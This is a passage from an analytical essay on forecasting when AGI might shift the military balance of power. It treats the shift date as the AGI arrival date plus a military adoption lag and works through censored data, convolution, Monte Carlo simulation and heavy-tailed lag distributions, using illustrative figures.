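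The averages also don't show the spread. An average of 12 years could mean that every programme takes 12 years, or that half take 6 and half take 18. If AGI arrived in 2027 and L followed the first pattern, a shift by 2035 would be impossible. If L followed the second, the chance would be 50%, because half of the programmes would finish in 2033.

Armed forces may also do some of the work of adoption before AGI exists. Hariri and Wingender measure the lag for a new gun from a point when other states usually had nothing like it. For AGI, the computers, security approvals, contracts and user habits may already be in place, and the first AGI may reach soldiers as an update to a program they already use. This is the best reason to think that L could be far shorter than the historical lags.

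The lag L can't be negative, because S covers only shifts that AGI itself causes. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, but a navy changed the military balance in 2028 with drones run by weaker AI. Counting that shift would give a lag of −2 years, but AGI didn't cause it, so it belongs in a separate forecast.

### Cases that have not finished

Adoption records always include some states that haven't adopted yet. Statisticians call such a case a *censored observation*, because the records show only that the lag is longer than a certain number of years. If a weapon first appeared in 2000 and a state still lacked it in 2023, when the arms data end, that state's lag is more than 23 years.

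In this invented example, eight armies each face a new technology. Five adopt it, after 2, 4, 5, 9 and 15 years. The other three have not adopted it when their records end, after 6, 12 and 20 years. These records differ in length because the technologies appeared at different times. The unfinished cases can be treated in several ways. When all eight lags have a value, the median is midway between the fourth and fifth shortest.

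| Treatment of the three unfinished cases | Median lag | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 years | 7.0 years |
| Pretend they adopted when the records ended | 7.5 years | 9.1 years |
| Give each a lag of 50 years | 12 years | 23.1 years |
| Use a survival curve | 9 years | Not determined |

Leaving out militaries that have not finished adopting a technology is an easy and serious mistake when estimating adoption lags. The slowest militaries are the most likely to be unfinished, so excluding them makes adoption look faster than it is.

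A *survival curve* uses every case for as long as its records last. Each time an army adopts the technology, we calculate what share of the armies that had been waiting until then continued to wait.

1. In year 2, one of the eight armies adopts, so 7/8 = 87.5% are still waiting.
2. In year 4, one of the remaining seven adopts, which leaves 87.5% × 6/7 = 75%.
3. In year 5, one of six adopts, which leaves 75% × 5/6 = 62.5%.
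4. The records of one army end in year 6. It drops out of the count without being treated as an adopter, so four armies are waiting when the next one adopts in year 9. That leaves 62.5% × 3/4 = 46.9%.
5. The records of another end in year 12. In year 15 one of the last two adopts, leaving 46.9% × 1/2 = 23.4%.

The median adoption lag is 9 years, when the share still waiting first falls below half. The records end at year 20 with 23% still waiting, so the curve doesn't determine a mean.

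The method assumes that an army whose records end in year 6 is as likely to adopt the technology later as other armies that have not adopted it by then. This fails for states that have decided never to buy a weapon, such as a small country that relies on its allies for tanks. The forecaster needs a separate probability that a state never adopts, like the probability that AGI never arrives.

For their map of average lags, Hariri and Wingender assign a lag of 50 years to every state that still hadn't adopted a weapon, and they cap observed lags at 50 years. They leave non-adopters out of their statistical analysis of what speeds adoption, such as war or a well-armed neighbour, though they say this choice isn't crucial.

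The 50-year figure is a convention, and its effect depends on how many cases it applies to. In the eight-army example, changing it from 50 to 30 would cut the mean from 23.1 to 15.6 years and leave the median at 12. It probably changes little for leading states, which eventually adopted nearly everything, but it may largely determine the average for poorer states. The map leaves out armed drones and the newest generation of fighters because both are still spreading and would have produced many unfinished cases.

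Generative AI is also an unfinished case. The public has had it since late 2022, so if it hasn't yet changed the expected result of a war between great powers, its lag is already about four years and still growing. A forecaster who left it out because it is incomplete would discard evidence of slow adoption.

### Technologies that never caught on

Survival curves don't help with technologies that are missing from the records. The arms data set includes an improved version of an existing weapon only if it was substantially more effective than its predecessor and proved so in widespread use. A weapon that looked revolutionary but then disappointed would have no adoption lags to average. For weapons that did succeed, the measured lag also tends to start late, at the first version that worked well. France's entry for breech-loading artillery, for instance, begins in 1877 with its first effective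 system.

A made-up example illustrates the size of this bias. If ten new technologies look promising, six of them spread, and half of the states adopt those six within five years, the records will show a 50% chance of adoption within five years. But a forecaster doesn't yet know whether the next promising technology will spread, so the right figure is 0.6 × 50% = 30%.

How much of this correction should apply to AGI is debatable, but a figure below 40% and above zero seems right. One common cause of failure, that the technology doesn't work, is mostly absent because T is by definition the date when a system works. But a system that works in a data centre may still be of limited use at sea under jamming, and Weisiger's argument about countermeasures applies to this case.

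The other records have selection problems that point in different directions. GAO's sample of costly programmes leans towards slow cases, while the GenAI.mil evidence leans towards fast ones because an office chatbot is about the easiest form of AI for an army to adopt. Most of this evidence is also American. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the United States' problem with military AI lies in its institutions, not its technology, while scarcity pushes its adversaries towards choices that are deadlier in practice. If he is right, American lags are longer than Russia or China would need.

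### A distribution for the lag

No single record measures L, so it makes sense to consider three broad cases of what would be enough to shift the balance, and to use the closest record for each. In the *software-like* case, better planning, intelligence, cyber operations and logistics using existing equipment are enough. In the *rapid-programme* case, armed forces also need new equipment of modest size, such as large numbers of drones. In the *major-programme* case, they need new ships, aircraft or submarines designed around AGI.

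The forecaster gives each case a probability and a curve, then combines them with the mixture method from the previous section. The figures below are illustrative, but readers can dispute each one separately.

- **Software-like, 40%.** Median 2 years, 90th percentile 5 years. Delivery of a model has taken from weeks to most of a year, and rewriting tactics takes longer. Two years assumes that much of the preparation happens before AGI arrives.
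- **Rapid-programme, 35%.** Median 6 years, 90th percentile 12 years. The pathway should take five, but almost half of its programmes started with immature technology, and some produced nothing usable.
- **Major-programme, 25%.** Median 15 years, 90th percentile 30 years. GAO's 12 years plus the five to seven that quick fleets and armies have needed to equip everyone would give 17 to 19. Programmes already under way when AGI arrives should take some time off that.

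If each curve is lognormal, the chance that the lag lasts five years or less is 90% in the software-like case, 37% in the rapid-programme case and 2% in the major-programme case. The weighted average of these chances is 0.40 × 90% + 0.35 × 37% + 0.25 × 2% = 49%. The same calculation gives the chance for any other number of years.

| Years after AGI | Software-like | Rapid-programme | Major-programme | Weighted mix |
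|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 21% |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 2% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% | 23% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% | 70% | 92% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 97% |

The mix has a median of about 5 years, a mean of 7.8 and a 90th percentile of 18. The running example's invented table is similar, with a median of 5 and a mean of 8, but it treats long lags more crudely. It puts a 10% chance on a lag of exactly 30 years, whereas the mix spreads that 10% over all lags above 18. The mix's mean falls within the five to ten years that Hariri and Wingender found for leading states. This is mildly reassuring at most, because the interval they measured starts and ends at different points from L.

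The weights are beliefs about what would be enough, and they matter more than the details of the curves. They are not shares of the defence budget, and they do not represent three routes running in parallel, in which case L would be the time taken by the fastest and the answer would be shorter. A reader who thinks software decides wars would raise the first weight, and one who agrees with Weisiger that the supply of platforms is the limit would raise the last.

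| Weights (software-like / rapid / major) | Median lag | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 3 years | 12 years |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 5 years | 18 years |
| 20 / 35 / 45 | 8 years | 23 years |

All three rows eventually reach 100%, so they leave out the chance that armed forces never adopt AGI widely enough to change the balance. The correction is the same as for the chance that AGI never arrives. A 5% chance of "never" multiplies every figure in the mix by 0.95, which delays the median by only a few months but raises the 90th percentile from 18 years to more than 23.

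## How are the arrival date and the lag added together?

AGI forecasts give a distribution for T and adoption records give a rough one for L, so S = T + L is the sum of two uncertain quantities. The simplest calculation assumes that T and L are independent, which means that knowing when AGI arrived would not help a forecaster predict how long armed forces would then take to use it. This assumption may well be false, since armed forces might adopt an early AGI faster than a late one, but it gives a baseline for the other cases.

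### Every arrival date with every lag

In the running example, the shift can come in 2032 in two ways. AGI can arrive in 2027 and military adoption can take 5 years, or AGI can arrive in 2030 and adoption can take 2 years. Because the arrival date T and the lag L are independent, the chance of each pair is the product of the two chances. The first pair has a chance of 40% × 40% = 16% and the second 30% × 30% = 9%, so the chance of a shift in 2032 is 25%.

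The same rule works for any year s:

P(S = s) = Σ P(T = t) × P(L = s − t), summed over every possible arrival date t.

For each arrival date, the calculation multiplies the probability of that date by the probability of the lag that would fill the years between it and s, then adds up the products. Mathematicians call this a *convolution*. The textbook chapter *Sums of Independent Random Variables* introduces it with two dice. A total of 4 can come from 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, each with a chance of 1/36, so its chance is 3/36.

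Four arrival dates and four lags make 16 combinations. Each cell below gives the shift date and, in brackets, its probability.

| | L = 2 (30%) | L = 5 (40%) | L = 12 (20%) | L = 30 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 2027 (40%)** | 2029 (12%) | 2032 (16%) | 2039 (8%) | 2057 (4%) |
| **T = 2030 (30%)** | 2032 (9%) | 2035 (12%) | 2042 (6%) | 2060 (3%) |
| **T = 2035 (20%)** | 2037 (6%) | 2040 (8%) | 2047 (4%) | 2065 (2%) |
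| **T = 2045 (10%)** | 2047 (3%) | 2050 (4%) | 2057 (2%) | 2075 (1%) |

Three dates (2032, 2047 and 2057) appear twice, which leaves 13 different dates. Sorting them and keeping a running total of their probabilities gives the distribution of S.

| Shift date S | Probability | Probability of a shift by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 12% | 12% |
| 2032 | 25% | 37% |
| 2035 | 12% | 49% |
| 2037 | 6% | 55% |
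| 2039 | 8% | 63% |
| 2040 | 8% | 71% |
| 2042 | 6% | 77% |
| 2047 | 7% | 84% |
| 2050 | 4% | 88% |
| 2057 | 6% | 94% |
| 2060 | 3% | 97% |
| 2065 | 2% | 99% |
| 2075 | 1% | 100% |

The median shift date is 2037 and the mean is 2039.3. The shift has a 12% chance of coming by 2029 and a 12% chance of coming after 2050, so a planner who accepted these invented inputs would have to take both possibilities equally seriously.

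Someone who wants the answer for only one date can skip most of this work. The chance of a shift by 2040, for instance, is the chance of each arrival date times the chance that the lag fits into the years left:

0.4 × P(L ≤ 13) + 0.3 × P(L ≤ 10) + 0.2 × P(L ≤ 5) + 0.1 × P(L ≤ −5) = 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0 = 71%.

This version also works when the lag has a smooth curve, because the forecaster only needs four values from it. When both inputs are smooth, the sum becomes an integral. That integral has a simple formula in special cases. For example, if the arrival date and the lag both follow bell curves, so does their total. Most other pairs, including two lognormals, have no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate the answer.

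### Why means add and medians do not

The median of S, the sum of the arrival date and the lag, is 2037. This is two years later than the sum of the median arrival date (2030) and the median lag (5 years). The mean of S is exactly the sum of the two means, 2031.3 + 8 = 2039.3.

The mean shift date is the mean arrival date plus the mean lag. Across a thousand possible futures, each with its own T and L, the shift dates add up to the total of the arrival dates plus the total of the lags, and dividing each total by a thousand gives its mean. This holds for distributions of any shape, and it would still hold if T and L were correlated.

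A median doesn't depend on how far the other values are from it, but those distances matter in a sum. In the running example, the earliest arrival date and the shortest lag are each 3 years below their medians. The next arrival date after the median is 5 years later, and the next lag above the median is 7 years longer. A value above the median for one input therefore always adds more years than a low value for the other can offset, so the shift comes by 2035 only if neither T nor L exceeds its median. The chance of that is 70% × 70% = 49%.

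The two-year gap in the example is partly due to its coarse steps, since 49% is close to half. Smooth curves show the effect more clearly. For the lognormal curve fitted to the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast and the illustrative mix of lags, adding the medians gives the end of 2035. Combining the full distributions gives a median in late 2038, about three years later. The chance that the shift comes by the end of 2035 is a little under 40%.

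The gap between the median of a total and the sum of the medians grows as more skewed quantities are added. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019) gives an example with three tasks, each with a median duration of 1 and a mean of 1.65. The means add up to the mean of the total, 4.95, but the median of the total is 3.98, not 3. A forecaster who added up median times for procurement, training and reorganisation to get L, then added L to the median arrival date, would make this mistake twice.

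Adding the most likely values can go wrong in the same way. In an example about buying 32 drones in GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion. When GAO simulates the uncertainty in each part, the median cost is $2.61 billion and the chance of staying within $2.47 billion is only about 15%. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, a house has about a 7% chance of being finished by the date on the original schedule. The running example is less extreme: its most likely arrival date (2027) and most likely lag (5 years) add up to 2032, and the chance of a shift by then is 37%.

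High percentiles don't add either, and their sum can be too low or too high. The 90th percentiles of T and L add up to 2047, but the 90th percentile of S is 2057. The 99th percentiles of T and L add up to 2075, but the 99th percentile of S is 2065, because AGI arriving extremely late and armed forces adopting it extremely slowly are unlikely to happen together. A planner who wants a "worst case" for S therefore needs the distribution of S.

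### The same sum by simulation

With smooth curves, or with more than two uncertain inputs, it is easier to run a Monte Carlo simulation. For 10,000 draws the recipe is:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw T from its distribution
    draw L from its distribution
    store S = T + L

sort the stored values from earliest to latest
median           = the 5,000th value
90th percentile  = the 9,000th value
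chance by 2035   = (number of values up to 2035) / 10,000
```

To draw T from the running example, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the cumulative column of the table. A number below 0.4 gives 2027, one from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 2030, one from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 2035, and anything higher gives 2045. If the first random number is 0.55, T is 2030. If a second random number, 0.82, gives a lag of 12 years, the shift in this future happens in 2042. Over many draws, about 6% pair 2030 with a 12-year lag, as in the table of combinations.

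The computer has to pick a new random number for the lag L. Reusing the one for the arrival date T would always pair early arrival with a short lag, a perfect positive correlation that the forecaster didn't intend.

For real curves, only the way of drawing random values changes. For the Metaculus curve, the computer draws z from a standard bell curve and sets the arrival date T to mid-2026 plus e^(1.47 + 1.32z) years. For the mix of lags, it picks the software-like, rapid-programme or major-programme case at random according to their weights, then draws a lag from that case's curve.

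This is a standard procedure in other fields. JCGM (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, gives the same steps in the same order: choose the number of trials, sample the inputs, compute the output for each sample, sort the outputs, and read off the summary figures. It also notes that the problem is not random. Once the forecaster has chosen the distributions of T and L, the distribution of S is fixed, and the random draws are only a convenient way to approximate it.

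### How many draws are enough?

Two simulations with different random numbers give slightly different answers. If the true probability is p and the simulation makes n draws, the typical error in the estimate, its *standard error*, is

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

The estimated chance of a shift by 2035 is p = 0.49. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so about 95% of such simulations would give an answer between 48% and 50%. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, which is why *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* gives 10,000 as the number of draws that keeps it to at most half a point for any estimated percentage. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws.

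A sampling error of half a point rarely matters, but it can when a probability is near a threshold. With 1,000 draws the standard error is 1.6 points, and roughly one simulation in four would put the chance of a shift by 2035 at 50% or more, giving a median of 2035 instead of 2037. With 10,000 draws this would happen about 2% of the time. This sensitivity is a good reason to publish the cumulative probabilities along with the median.

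More draws reduce only the error from random sampling. If a forecaster puts 40% on AGI in 2027 when the evidence supports only 20%, the simulation will give a 12% chance of a shift by 2029 instead of 6%, and more draws won't correct that.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI might be able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of its models uses the same kind of sum as T + L, with more terms. It starts from the date when AI would max out a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds a series of uncertain gaps, such as the time needed to learn to handle large codebases or to work without outside feedback.

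Lifland later tested changes to the assumptions, simulating 5,000 futures for each, and thought this sample size left the medians uncertain by a month or two. His changes moved this model's median by 15 months, more than half of that because he modelled diminishing returns to research differently. The group also found a coding error that had shifted the median by about 9 months. In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The modelling choices thus affected the results tens of times more than random sampling did.

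Coding errors, at least, are easy to look for. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends starting with small cases and checking that the program reproduces the known properties of some of them. The running example can serve as such a case. If the program doesn't give about 12% by 2029, 49% by 2035 and 88% by 2050, it has a mistake, which the forecaster should find before loading any real distributions.

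### A chance that the shift never comes

The running example assumes that the shift comes eventually. If there is a 5% chance that AGI never arrives, and a 5% chance that armed forces never adopt it widely enough, the probability that the shift happens is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance that it never does.

Forecasts often leave this possibility out. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress in AI will continue, perhaps at varying rates. They consider another "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, plausible and name possible causes, such as a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation, but they don't develop the scenario in detail. A winter that only delayed AGI would belong in the late part of T's distribution, while a permanent one would add to the chance of no shift.

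The same correction applies to S as to T and L, so a 10% chance of no shift means multiplying every cumulative probability by 0.9.

| | Shift certain to come | 10% chance of no shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2029 | 12% | 10.8% |
| Shift by 2035 | 49% | 44.1% |
| Shift by 2037 | 55% | 49.5% |
| Shift by 2039 | 63% | 56.7% |
| Median | 2037 | 2039 |
| 90th percentile | 2057 | 2075 |
| After 2050 or never | 12% | 20.8% |
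| Mean | 2039.3 | Does not exist |

The near-term figures hardly change, so someone planning for 2029 can ignore the correction. The median moves only two years, while the 90th percentile moves to the last date in the example. The median stays at 2039 with a 20% chance of no shift and moves to 2042 with a 30% chance.

As with T, S has no mean if there is a chance of "never". This causes trouble in simulations, where the programmer has to store some value for the futures without a shift. Storing 2100 gives a mean of 2045.4, while storing 9999, a common code for missing data, gives 2835.3. If the program drops these futures, the mean returns to 2039.3, which is the mean date *if* the shift happens but is easily mistaken for an unconditional forecast.

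Percentiles don't have this problem, because "never" sorts to the end of the list. JCGM notes that some distributions have no mean, but that one can always give an interval containing the quantity with a stated probability. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly reported some of their 90th percentiles only as later than 2050. The safest summary of S is therefore a median, a few percentiles and a separate chance of no shift.

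### Which uncertainty drives the spread?

If the shift does come, how much of the uncertainty about its date comes from T and how much from L? For independent quantities the variances add, so each input's share is easy to calculate. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

- for T, 0.4 × 4.3² + 0.3 × 1.3² + 0.2 × 3.7² + 0.1 × 13.7² = 29.4;
- for L, 0.3 × 6² + 0.4 × 3² + 0.2 × 4² + 0.1 × 22² = 66.

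The variance of S is 29.4 + 66 = 95.4, of which the lag accounts for 66 / 95.4 = 69%. The standard deviation of S is 9.8 years. Knowing the exact arrival date would reduce it to 8.1 years, while knowing the exact lag would reduce it to 5.4 years.

A research funder might conclude that the money should go to studying how armed forces adopt technology. GAO's *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis* gives the general reason that managers who know which inputs strongly affect the result can spend their resources on learning more about those inputs. The shortage of forecasts of L also supports this conclusion.

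But the 69% depends heavily on the inputs. Here is the same lag distribution with four distributions of T that have already come up.

| Distribution of T | Variance of T | Lag's share of the variance of S |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical forecaster Early (2027 to 2031) | 1.3 | 98% |
| Running example | 29.4 | 69% |
| Early and Late, averaging their probabilities | 127.6 | 34% |
| Lognormal curve fitted to Metaculus, mid-2026 | 509 | 11% |

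The more confident a person is that AGI will come soon, the more of their uncertainty about when a military shift will happen comes from how quickly armed forces will adopt it. Someone with the November views of the AI Futures Project would learn most from studying procurement, while someone who finds both 2030 and 2060 plausible would learn more from studying AI progress. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because an overconfident forecaster gives the arrival date T too small a variance and then concludes that research on T isn't needed. According to GAO's guide to cost risk, the ranges experts give have covered only 60% to 85% of the possible outcomes, so overconfidence is a risk for both the arrival date and the lag.

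Variance is also an awkward measure for skewed distributions, because squaring the distances from the mean gives extreme cases a lot of weight. The 30-year lag alone contributes 48.4 of the 66 in the variance of L, or about half the variance of S. Most of the Metaculus figure likewise comes from the poorly determined far end of the fitted curve. A funder considering research on the lag should first ask whether it mainly needs to know how likely the slowest case is.

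Planners often need to answer a narrower question, such as whether the shift will come by 2032. With the same inputs, the arrival date matters slightly more than the lag for this question, although the lag dominates the overall spread. The probability of a shift by 2032 is 37%. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is p × (1 − p), which here is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. Learning that AGI arrives in 2027 would raise the probability to 70%, learning that it arrives in 2030 would lower it to 30%, and a later date would make it zero. On average, learning the arrival date T would cut the uncertainty to 0.147, a reduction of 37%, while learning the lag L would cut it to 0.159, a reduction of 32%.

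The same approach can also show which parameters drive T. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random. The median year is delayed most when returns to software research diminish faster or automation spreads more slowly across research tasks. The other parameters have modest effects. Nobody seems to have done this for L, where the obvious candidates to vary are the weights of the three cases.

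A funder also can't tell from the shares how much research could reduce each uncertainty. Forecasters still disagree by decades after years of work on AI timelines, so another study of T may not narrow it much. The lag may be easier to learn about because armed forces are already adopting weaker AI, and anyone with access can time how long a new model takes to change what a unit does. Governments can also shorten L by preparing, which they can't do as easily for T. I'd guess this strengthens the case for studying the lag in the running example, but a forecaster should recalculate the shares with their own distributions before deciding.

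## What does a long tail of slow adoption do to the forecast?

The 30-year lag accounts for about half the variance of the shift date. It is also the hardest entry in the running example to check, because observing a lag that long takes 30 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know which results depend on it.

### Longer lags and likelier long lags

A forecaster can change how long the slowest case lasts or how likely it is. People describe both changes as "a longer tail", but they affect the shift date differently. The table shows the effect of each kind of change on the running example, with the arrival dates kept the same.

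| Lag distribution | Median lag | Median S | Mean S | Shift by 2035 | Shift after 2050 | 95th percentile of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 years | 2037 | 2039.3 | 49% | 12% | 2060 |
| 30-year lag cut to 12 years | 5 years | 2037 | 2037.5 | 49% | 3% | 2050 |
| 30-year lag extended to 60 years | 5 years | 2037 | 2042.3 | 49% | 12% | 2090 |
| 30-year lag raised from 10% to 20%, 5-year lag lowered from 40% to 30% | 5 years | 2039 | 2041.8 | 42% | 22% | 2065 |

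Cutting the 30-year lag to 12 years leaves the median shift date at 2037, because the earliest shift with this lag still comes in 2027 + 12 = 2039. The chance of a shift after 2050 drops from 12% to 3%, all of it from cases where AGI arrives in 2045 and adoption takes 12 years. Extending the 30-year lag to 60 years changes neither the median nor the chance of a shift after 2050, because every shift with a 30-year lag already came after 2050. But it makes the mean 3 years later and the 95th percentile 30 years later.

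Making the slow case more likely also moves the median date of the shift. If the chance of a 30-year lag rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance of a 5-year lag falls by the same ten points, the median lag is still 5 years, because there is a 60% chance that the lag is 5 years or less. But an arrival in 2027 or 2030 followed by a 5-year lag, which would put the shift in 2032 or 2035, becomes a quarter less likely. The chance of a shift by 2037 falls from 55% to 48%, so the median date moves to 2039, and the chance of a shift after 2050 rises to 22%.

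Two forecasters can thus agree on the median arrival date and the median lag but still differ by two years on the median shift date and by ten percentage points on the probability that the shift comes after 2050. For most planning questions, debating how likely very slow adoption is would be more useful than debating whether it would take 30 years or 60.

### What makes a tail heavy

No lag in the running example exceeds 30 years, but a smooth curve gives some probability to every lag, so it matters how fast that probability falls as lags get longer. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Uniform asymptotics for the tail probability of weighted sums with heavy tails* (2014) defines this formally as the average of e^(tL), where L is the lag, being infinite for every positive number t. An exponential distribution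 isn't heavy-tailed, because this average is finite when t is small enough.

Here are three curves for the lag, all with a median of 5 years.

- **Exponential.** The chance of a lag above x years is 2^(−x/5), so every extra 5 years halves it.
- **Lognormal.** The standard deviation on the log scale is 1, which puts the 90th percentile at 18 years, as in the illustrative mix of lags.
- **Power law.** The chance of a lag above x years is ½ × (5/x)^α. The number α is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, every doubling of the lag halves the chance, and the shortest possible lag is 2.5 years.

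| | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag above 10 years | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Lag above 30 years | 1.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Lag above 60 years | 0.02% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Lag above 100 years | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Mean lag | 7.2 years | 8.2 years | Infinite |

The exponential and power-law curves have the same median and almost the same chance of a lag above 10 years. But the power law makes a lag above 30 years five times as likely as the exponential does, and a lag above 60 years about 170 times as likely. It would be hard to tell the curves apart using data on ordinary cases, which mostly take less than 10 years.

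A heavy tail doesn't guarantee a large probability at any particular date, because the definition only concerns how the probability behaves at very long lags. A power law with α = 2 gives a 1.4% chance of a lag above 30 years, slightly less than the exponential, but its chance of a lag above 60 years is 14 times the exponential's.

### When the average does not exist

The mean lag equals the area under the curve showing the chance that the lag exceeds each value. For the power law with α = 1, the part of this area between 10 and 100 years is 2.5 × ln 10 = 5.8 years. Each further tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 years, adds another 5.8 years, so the mean is infinite, as it is for every power law with α of 1 or less. When α is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

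*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists quantities that such curves can describe, including casualties from major earthquakes and pandemics, the sizes of wars and the cost overruns of IT projects.

A simulation will print an average lag even when the true average is infinite. With α = 1, a typical run of 10,000 draws gives an average of about 27 years and a typical run of a million gives about 39, because a larger sample is likelier to include an enormous lag. The median stays close to 5 years in both. Shares of variance, like the 69% that the lag contributes in the running example, are also meaningless when one of the variances is infinite.

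Even when the mean is finite, an average of observed cases can be a poor estimate of it. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), a study of power cuts, points out that the standard error of an estimated mean is infinite for any α up to 2. It averages the logarithms of the costs instead, which works for every α. For the power-law lags above, the same method gives a typical lag of 6.8 years. But adding this figure to the mean arrival date doesn't give the mean shift date, so percentiles, which exist for every curve, remain the better choice for S.

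### When one tail dominates the sum

If the lag is heavy-tailed and the arrival date isn't, the chance of an extremely late shift depends almost entirely on the lag. In *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008) prove more generally that, for large enough values, the chance that a sum exceeds a value is close to the chance that its heavy-tailed part alone does.

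Waiting a few years for AGI barely changes the probability of a very long lag under the power law. The chance of a lag above 100 years is 2.5%, and the chance of one above 105 years is 2.4%. With the exponential, those 5 years would halve the chance. Under the *principle of a single big jump* in probability theory, when independent quantities have heavy tails of this kind, a huge total nearly always comes from one huge value rather than several fairly large ones.

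The result requires T and L to be independent. The heavy tail of L must be regular enough for the single-big-jump principle to hold, as it is for lognormals and power laws. The tail of T must also become negligible relative to the tail of L, which always happens if T has a latest possible date. If the two tails are of similar weight, their probabilities add.

To show how far out is "far enough", the next table combines the running example's arrival dates with each of the three lag curves. A shift after 2057 means that the wait for AGI from 2027 plus the lag exceeds 30 years, so the table compares the chance of such a shift with the chance that the lag alone exceeds 30 years.

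| Lag curve | Lag above 30 years | Shift after 2057 | Ratio | Ratio for 100 years (shift after 2127) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.6% | 4.2% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Lognormal | 3.7% | 6.1% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 8.3% | 10.5% | 1.3 | 1.05 |

At increasingly distant dates, the ratios for the heavy-tailed curves approach 1, while the exponential's ratio stays at 2.7. But at the dates planners care about, the approximation is poor even for the power law, which gives a 10.9% chance of a lag above 23 years but a 16.4% chance of a shift after 2050. Forecasters can use the theorem to see which input controls the extreme cases, but they still have to do the full sum.

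The choice of curve has almost no effect on the near-term forecast. The chance of a shift by 2035 is between 42% and 43% with all three curves, so someone who needs only that figure doesn't have to choose between them.

The arrival date sometimes has a heavier tail than the adoption lag. The lognormal fitted to the mid-2026 Metaculus forecast has a log-scale standard deviation of 1.32, compared with 0.54 for major programmes, the slowest case in the illustrative mix of lags. Of two lognormals, the one with the larger log-scale standard deviation has the heavier tail, whatever their medians. With these inputs, there is about a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 50 years and a 0.3% chance that adoption does. If the shift hadn't come by the 2080s, the usual reason would be that AGI was late.

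A nonzero chance of "never" outweighs all of these tails, because it doesn't shrink however far out one looks.

### Weapon programmes

Nobody seems to have fitted a tail distribution to military adoption lags. The closest evidence comes from the durations of American weapon programmes, which cover one step of adoption, and from overruns in IT projects, which resemble the work of integrating an AGI into existing systems.

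*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) covers over 200 major programmes and subprogrammes begun since the early 1960s. They took 6.9 years on average from official start to first operational capability, with a median of 6.6. An exponential distribution with that median would have a mean of 9.5 years, so the typical spread is much narrower than exponential. The F-35 fighter and the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft are among the outliers. The slowest programme in each category took more than twice that category's median, but a lag with a median of 5 years would have to reach six times its median to exceed 30 years.

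Delays relative to the plan are more lopsided. Dwyer finds mean schedule growth of 31% and a median of 15%, because a minority of programmes with large delays pulls up the average. *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 120 programmes. For those that started in the 2000s, the mean slip was 32% and the median 21%. The spread was larger in that decade than in the 1970s, but a statistical test found no significant difference between decades, and each decade had only 12 to 35 programmes.

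*Benchmarking Schedules for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (Light, Leonard and colleagues, RAND, 2018) fitted lognormal curves to the time that 94 programmes took to reach a first operational capability. The standard deviation on the log scale was about 0.3 for missiles, 0.4 for aircraft, electronics and space systems, and 0.6 for a small "other" category. If the adoption lag were lognormal with a median of 5 years and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.43, the value for space systems, it would have about a one in 65,000 chance of exceeding 30 years.

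That figure is too low to use for L. Light and colleagues first adjusted for each programme's budget and type, so their curves show only the spread among similar programmes, but an AGI could reach the battlefield through very different ones. They also assumed a lognormal shape, partly because it rules out negative durations, and didn't test it against heavier-tailed alternatives.

Still, weapon programmes give little support to a power law. Their delays are common but mostly moderate, and the long lags in the mix come mainly from not knowing which kind of programme a shift would need.

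### IT projects

Software projects show a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies. Among the 4,677 with usable cost data, the median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. The largest overrun relative to budget was on a workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

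They fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. The published exponent of 2.3 is for the density curve, so the tail exponent α, as defined above, is one less, or 1.3. Costs therefore have a finite mean and an infinite variance. A goodness-of-fit test rejected a lognormal but not the power law. For some higher cut-offs, roughly 7 to 19 times the estimate, α fell below 1, which would make the mean infinite.

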